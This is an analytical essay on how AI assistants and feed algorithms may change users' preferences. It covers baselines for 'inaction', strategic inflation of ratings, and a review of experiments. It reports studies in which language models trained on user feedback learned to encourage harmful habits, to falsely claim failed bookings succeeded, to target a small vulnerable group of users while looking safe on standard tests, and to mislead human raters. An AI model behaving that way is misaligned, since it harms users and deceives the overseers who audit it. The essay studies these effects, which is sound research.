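Bykvist's view and a weighted average can conflict in Carroll and colleagues' example of a person whose two selves both prefer inaction. Over ten steps, the first self scores inaction at 50 and a policy of influence at 5, while the second scores inaction at 250 and influence at 205. If both selves score both policies and the weights are fixed, inaction's average is 45 higher whatever the weights are, so the system chooses inaction, as both selves prefer.

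But if the system leaves her alone, the second self never exists, so on Bykvist's view that self's opinion of inaction doesn't count. Inaction then scores 50, while influence scores a weighted average of 5 and 205, which exceeds 50 unless the first self has a weight of at least 0.775. A designer who wants to follow the selves' preference whenever they all agree has to count some selves' opinions of outcomes in which they never exist. Whether to do so is a choice of principle that more accurate ratings wouldn't settle.

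Both approaches also need a common scale. Subtracting 7 from every rating the adoptive mother gives doesn't change her preferences or choices. But it lowers her rating of the adoption from 9 to 2, and then no set of weights favours adopting. Armstrong and Mindermann regard such shifts as unproblematic when inferring a single reward function, because the shifts don't change which behaviour is best. But a shift can change the answer when we weigh two selves' ratings against each other, and the selves' choices don't show which scale is right.

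Experiences that seem to matter equally to both selves might help to set a common scale. If original Bob and converted Bob dislike a toothache equally, researchers could ask each of them how many days of toothache he would accept to get his way. If many different experiences gave the same exchange rate, that would support comparing the two selves but not prove the comparison valid, because a critic could say that the toothache is worse for one of them. Without a common scale, a designer can still rely on comparisons that each self makes by its own standard, as ParetoUD does, but would have to accept that this approach will often recommend doing nothing.

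### When each self inflates its ratings

Even a sound common scale would work only if the selves used it honestly. Under real-time reward, original Bob and converted Bob can each keep reporting exaggerated numbers to outweigh the other, which Carroll and colleagues call strategic voting.

This can happen even if Bob isn't plotting against his later self. He may have learned from other products that mild complaints change nothing. The larger number then reflects his tactics as well as his preferences.

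Limiting the range of ratings stops the escalation, but it lets anyone who starts out opposed to a change block it. Suppose the system accepts only numbers from −100 to 100. Original Bob gives inaction 100 and conspiracy theories −100, and converted Bob gives conspiracy theories 100. Over H steps, inaction is worth 100H and conversion is worth 100H − 200, because original Bob scores the first step. Conversion therefore scores lower however long the interaction lasts. Tired Diana can block her trainer in the same way. The system also couldn't distinguish mild reluctance from horror, because everyone would report the extremes.

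More elaborate voting rules can't fully solve the problem either. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if three or more outcomes can win, every deterministic voting rule based on rankings is either a dictatorship or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting her preferences. Researchers could still measure how serious the problem is among real users by telling one group how a system will use their ratings and telling another group nothing. If both groups gave similar ratings, a designer would have less reason to worry about inflation. If the informed group gave more extreme ratings, adding up their ratings would reward exaggeration.

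### What counts as doing nothing

Whichever selves a designer listens to, influence is defined relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A feed that must show something has no obvious way to do nothing. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing news as inaction because they expect that a recommender based on users' votes would show news by default. They admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

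Researchers have used several baselines to study how social media algorithms amplify content. The most common is probably a feed that shows the newest posts first. Others are a different recommender, random recommendations and no platform at all. An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Suppose that after three months with a new recommender, 40% of the articles a reader chooses are partisan. The table gives the percentage each alternative would have produced.

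| Baseline | Partisan articles under the baseline | Effect of the new recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 45% | 5 points less partisan |
| The recommender already in use | 50% | 10 points less partisan |
| No platform | 30% | 10 points more partisan |
| Random articles | 20% | 20 points more partisan |

The same recommender moderates the reader's views by two of these baselines and polarises them by the other two. A regulator that allowed a shift of up to 15 points in either direction would pass the recommender under every baseline except random articles. A chronological feed used as the baseline would count as having no influence, though it leaves the reader 15 points more partisan than she would have been without the platform.

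Each baseline has its own weaknesses. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, and it depends on the accounts the reader follows, which the platform may have suggested. Random articles are not chosen to increase engagement, but hardly anyone would choose to read them. Without the platform, the reader would spend her time somewhere else, perhaps on a rival platform that influences her more.

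Comparing each version with the last is easiest, because companies already test new versions on some of their users. But small changes can add up. If a company permits shifts of up to 3 points per version, and each of twenty successive versions makes readers 2 points more partisan, every version passes and readers end up 40 points more partisan.

When an assistant is already in daily use, the baseline's start date also matters. Suppose Diana's trainer has reminded her to run every morning for a year, and she would soon give up without the reminders. If the baseline is silence from today on, continuing the reminders influences her, so a rule against all influence would require the trainer to stop. If the baseline is her usual routine, the same rule would require the trainer to continue, because stopping would influence her. If the baseline is a life in which she never had a trainer, she might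 not be a runner, and even her present wish to keep running would be a product of the trainer's influence.

Carroll and colleagues think that a baseline of inaction is still useful for theory, and that designers should be especially careful about influence where inaction is hard to define. In some cases, experiments could show that the choice of baseline matters little. A company could randomly assign volunteers to different feeds or to no feed, and later compare their preferences. If all the baselines led to nearly the same preferences, it would hardly matter which one a regulator used.

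If different baselines led to different preferences, part of the dispute would come from asking different questions. Someone deciding whether a platform should exist needs to compare it with life without the platform. An engineer choosing between two versions can compare them directly, without a neutral baseline. But a rule that forbids or limits influence does need one, because it protects the preferences that people would have had under that baseline. To defend its choice, a regulator would have to explain why people have a claim to those preferences rather than to the ones they would have had under a different baseline.

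## Evidence that AI systems steer people, and what they change

Researchers have run randomised experiments on chatbots and feeds, and have trained language models to see whether they learn to influence people. The results are easy to misread because several different things can change. Suppose someone who always ordered tea orders coffee after a month with an assistant. Her preference may have changed. Or she may like tea as much as ever but now believe the assistant's claim that it ruins her sleep. Perhaps only her behaviour has changed, because the assistant now lists coffee first. If the evidence is a survey, perhaps only her report has changed, because she understood the question differently. In a DR-MDP where θ includes beliefs, a new preference or belief is a change in θ, but a change only in behaviour or reports is not.

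### Training a model on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get good ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. After every round, the researchers retrained the model on these ratings. The conversations began from about 128,000 prompts in four settings:

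| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encouragement of a harmful habit, such as drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that a booking has failed, which she cannot see for herself | To claim success, or to talk her out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | The good experience she has if she takes the step | To leave out the drawbacks, so that she takes it |
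| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The original model had been through safety training and rarely behaved badly in most of these settings, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then reduced the share of users who rewarded encouragement to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The descriptions hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the model still treated the two groups differently without the hints. A developer checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss this behaviour. The model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency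 to tell people what they want to hear.

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about bookings to steering users away from making them, which is harder to notice.

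These experiments measured reports (the ratings) and, in the advice setting, the simulated users' behaviour, but not preferences. The therapy users wanted encouragement from the start, so the model exploited existing preferences and did not need to create new ones. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn influence that is rewarded almost immediately. They do not show whether it would learn to convert someone like Bob, where the reward comes later.

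### Training with real people's feedback

Models can mislead real raters too. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers from models before and after training on human feedback. Training made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Raters accepted wrong answers more often, by 24% on reading questions and 18% on programming tasks. The trained models changed the raters' beliefs about whether an answer was right.

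In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this and other changes had weakened the part of the training that limited sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the effect came from user feedback, but it is consistent with the simulations.

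In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this incentive directly in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values. Users usually don't know when they have come to believe something false, so they can't mark a conversation down for it as they can for something they regret.

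However, developers rarely train on users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. They often use the scores of a reward model, also called a preference model. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts, such as requests for a moral verdict, that were designed to invite disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt. The replies that the preference model scored highest were disempowering about as often as the rest. For this preference model at least, the incentive to influence people in these ways was much weaker than the raw ratings suggest.

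### How long persuasion lasts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well AI systems can persuade people in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

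The AI systems moved people further than any group of humans did:

| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 points |

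The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or one of 18 professional canvassers. Compared with a control conversation, the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade, so these results show what such systems can do, not what they learn to do from feedback. The results also suggest that much of the change was in beliefs. Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted almost all the variation in how persuasive it was. When the researchers limited an AI system to human-length messages at human speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Someone who supports a policy after hearing that it would shorten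 hospital waiting times may still want what she wanted before. If the claim is false, her new opinion rests on a mistake she may not notice, since participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

Most of the effect had faded when 2,782 participants rated the policies again five to ten months later. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

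This matters for the theorem about long horizons, which assumes that one influencing action changes θ permanently. A single political conversation evidently doesn't change θ permanently for most people. An assistant that gained from the change would have to keep renewing it, as the system in Bob's example does. Daily conversations might make this easy, but the experiments did not test them.

### Wanting more and liking it less

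Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested regular conversations in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to intensely friendly. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers set the degree of friendliness precisely by adjusting the model's internal activations. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

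The study distinguishes liking an experience from wanting more of it. In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, reports of sadness when conversations ended increased, and did so faster with the friendly versions. At the end of the month, participants who had used a friendly version were 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship than those who had used a cold one. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

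This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring a change in what people want. It also resembles the clickbait example, because first-session ratings overestimate how much people will like the friendly versions later. Developers who trained on ratings of single conversations would select for friendliness that loses its appeal. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to emotional or social health that might offset this.

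However, the interest in companionship may not be a new preference. People who had never talked to a friendly chatbot may have discovered that they enjoy it, in which case θ stayed the same and they learned about it. Consistent with this, the friendly versions were still more engaging than the cold ones at the end. Participants' belief that AI systems are conscious also rose by 4.9 points, and someone who believes this has a new reason to want an AI system's company.

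Most of the evidence is what participants reported, but the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The friendly versions as a group did not lead to significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones. Moderately friendly versions led to the most, but the coldest versions also led to many. The behaviour therefore only partly supports what people reported.

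Chatbots can also change how people intend to treat each other. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. One version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. Sycophancy reduced people's prosocial intentions and promoted dependence on AI. Participants were reporting how they expected to behave, and those reports could change even if their values did not. Someone who still thinks that people in the wrong should apologise will have less reason to apologise if a chatbot has convinced her that she was right.

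### Signs of influence in ordinary conversations

Experiments like these put people in conversations they might never have had. To study ordinary use, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A language model rated the conversations on a four-level severity scale, and in a validation sample over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

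Conversations with a severe potential to distort beliefs made up 0.076% of the total. Most often, Claude confirmed what a user already suspected, for example that other people were conspiring against her. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. Signs that a user had acted against her own values appeared in 0.018%. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote that the message "wasn't me". The researchers found no cases in this sample of people making value judgements that were not their own.

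This last result does not rule out that Claude changes what people value. The method detects such a change only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed may see nothing wrong. A single conversation also does not show what the user valued a year earlier. The rates for beliefs and actions are probably too low for similar reasons. But the study has no control group, so some of these users might have reached the same beliefs without Claude. Many already had suspicions and asked Claude to confirm them.

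### Switching feed algorithms off and on

Field experiments on social media can run for longer and use real products. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election with more than 20,000 people on each of Facebook and Instagram. Randomly chosen users saw the newest posts first instead of their usual feed. Over three months, this reduced the time they spent on the platforms and changed what they saw, but it had no significant effect on political polarisation, knowledge or other main attitudes.

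*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports a companion experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, in which Nyhan and colleagues reduced the posts people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs changed detectably. These large, careful studies count against Russell's suggestion that feed algorithms have transformed people's politics by making them more predictable. At the least, three months with a different feed would not undo any such changes.

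An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests why changes that AI systems make to people's opinions might be hard to undo. Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023, which for some meant switching feeds. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several current issues, but those who switched away from it did not become less conservative. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

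The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following these activists after it was switched off. A chronological feed can preserve the effects of an earlier algorithm, so for existing users it is a poor stand-in for inaction by the system. The null results from Facebook and Instagram show that removing those platforms' algorithms for three months changes little, but they leave open how the algorithms affected users when they first joined.

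None of these experiments separates beliefs from preferences. An opinion about the war in Ukraine, for instance, depends on both what someone believes is happening there and what they care about. The experiments also don't show that an algorithm steered people in order to increase engagement. X's algorithm may have shifted opinions as a side effect of showing posts that people were likely to click on that day.

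### When only the answers change

Most of this evidence comes from asking people questions, and answers can change while the underlying reward stays fixed. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, produced such changes deliberately. They taught participants the rules of a simple driving game, in which each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants then saw pairs of short routes and chose one from each. The researchers had set the points, so they knew the reward function and could keep it the same for everyone.

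People can make these choices differently even when they use the same points. Suppose one route collects three coins in three moves but leads away from the destination, while another goes straight towards it for three moves. The first route has earned 0 points so far and the second −3, so someone who compares the points so far will choose the first. But a driver who then heads for the destination will finish with 3 more points after taking the second route, so someone who judges the quality of the driving will choose that one.

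The researchers tried three ways of getting people to use one standard or the other:

| Method | People per group | Choices based on points so far | Choices based on good driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant score for each route | 39 to 43 | Clear increase | Clear increase |
| Train people to use the standard | 10 | Clear increase | Clear increase |
| Train them in one game, test them in another | 10 | Clear increase | No difference |
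| Change only the wording of the question | 9 | Small increase | No significant increase |

For the last method, one group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The groups were small. Each person made dozens of choices, and the statistical tests compared individual choices, so the tests may overstate how certain the results are.

An assistant that misunderstood these choices could infer a change in θ where there was none. Suppose a coin is always worth 1 point to someone, but the assistant assumes that people always choose by the points earned so far. When she picks the direct route, the assistant infers that she dislikes coins, because otherwise the route with the coins would have scored higher. If a new question then leads her to pick the route with the coins, the assistant wrongly infers that she has come to like them.

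The same doubt applies to studies of chatbots. Comparing groups that answer identical questions removes the effect of the wording, but a month of friendly conversation might change how people use a 100-point scale. Lasting effects are harder to explain this way. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a shift still visible after months is unlikely to come from people telling researchers what they want to hear. However, this argument covers only the small part of the original effect that lasted that long.

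### What these systems lack

None of these systems was an assistance-game assistant, which is designed to maintain explicit uncertainty about θ and to treat people's reactions as evidence about it. Some were language models trained on ratings, and others followed instructions to persuade or had their friendliness set by researchers. The feed algorithms ranked posts largely by predicted engagement.

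The evidence on false reports doesn't carry over directly to assistance games. The booking model gave false reports because its reward was the user's rating. An assistance game removes that incentive if the assistant takes into account that the user can't see the failed booking.

An assistance-game assistant that maximises real-time reward still has an incentive to change θ itself if its model allows θ to change. An assistant that assumes θ is fixed has no such incentive, because its model rules out changing θ. It may still change people's preferences as a side effect, and will then treat the new preferences as ones they always had. No experiment described here tests either prediction.

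### A test with real listeners

A direct test needs preferences that can change within weeks without harm. Taste in unfamiliar music would work, because people often grow fonder of music they hear repeatedly. Participants could use a music app for 20 minutes a day for six weeks, requesting or skipping pieces as they liked. For each participant, the app would have 500 pieces in one of two styles, chosen at random, and only 30 in the other, so that someone who came to love the larger collection would be easier to please.

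The researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups:

- **Control:** the same app and music with the assistant switched off, so that participants choose from a randomly ordered list. Their tastes estimate the natural reward evolution.
- **Feedback:** an assistant trained to maximise thumbs up.
- **Fixed θ:** an assistance-game assistant that is uncertain about the listener's taste and assumes it never changes.
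- **Moving θ:** an assistance-game assistant that has learned from earlier listeners how tastes change, and maximises real-time reward over the six weeks.

The main measure would be how far tastes move towards the larger collection, compared with the control group. The random draw matters because one style might be more appealing. If listeners move towards whichever style has more pieces, its appeal cannot explain the shift.

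Each of the four possible changes needs its own measure, taken before the six weeks, at the end, and again after three months without the app:

| What might change | Measure |
|---|---|
| Preferences | The most that participants would pay to keep pieces they have never heard, with a random price deciding whether they buy, so that honesty is their best strategy |
| Beliefs | Paid questions about the styles and the collection, followed by the correct answers and a second round of offers |
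| Reports | Ratings of routes in a game with fixed points, to detect changes in how participants use the scale |
| Behaviour | What they request, skip and listen to outside the app |

If participants' offers for one style rise and stay higher after they learn the correct answers, false beliefs about the music are unlikely to explain the increase. Some participants may still have discovered a taste they already had. Having them listen to several pieces in each style before the experiment would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

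The researchers should also record the assistants' choices, because an assistant can try to steer a listener and fail. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India, similarly distinguishes a model's propensity to manipulate from how well the manipulation works. In the music experiment, an assistant that plays something it expects the listener to enjoy less today might be steering her, but it might also be learning what she likes. The fixed-θ assistant has a reason to learn her tastes but no reason to steer her. If the moving-θ assistant gives up more of today's enjoyment than the fixed-θ assistant does, and does so in favour of the larger collection, that would be evidence of steering.

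Each group would need about 400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. If 89% of participants finished, as in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, the researchers would have to recruit about 450 per group, or 1,800 in all. If the moving-θ group ended up with tastes closer to the larger collection than the fixed-θ group, and its assistant had made the extra sacrifices, this would be direct evidence that an assistance-game assistant can learn to change what people want. If only the ratings differed, the experiment would have found a change in what people reported. If the assistant had tried to steer people but their tastes matched the control group's, the incentive to steer would be real, but the assistant would be too weak, or people's tastes too stable, for it to matter over six weeks.
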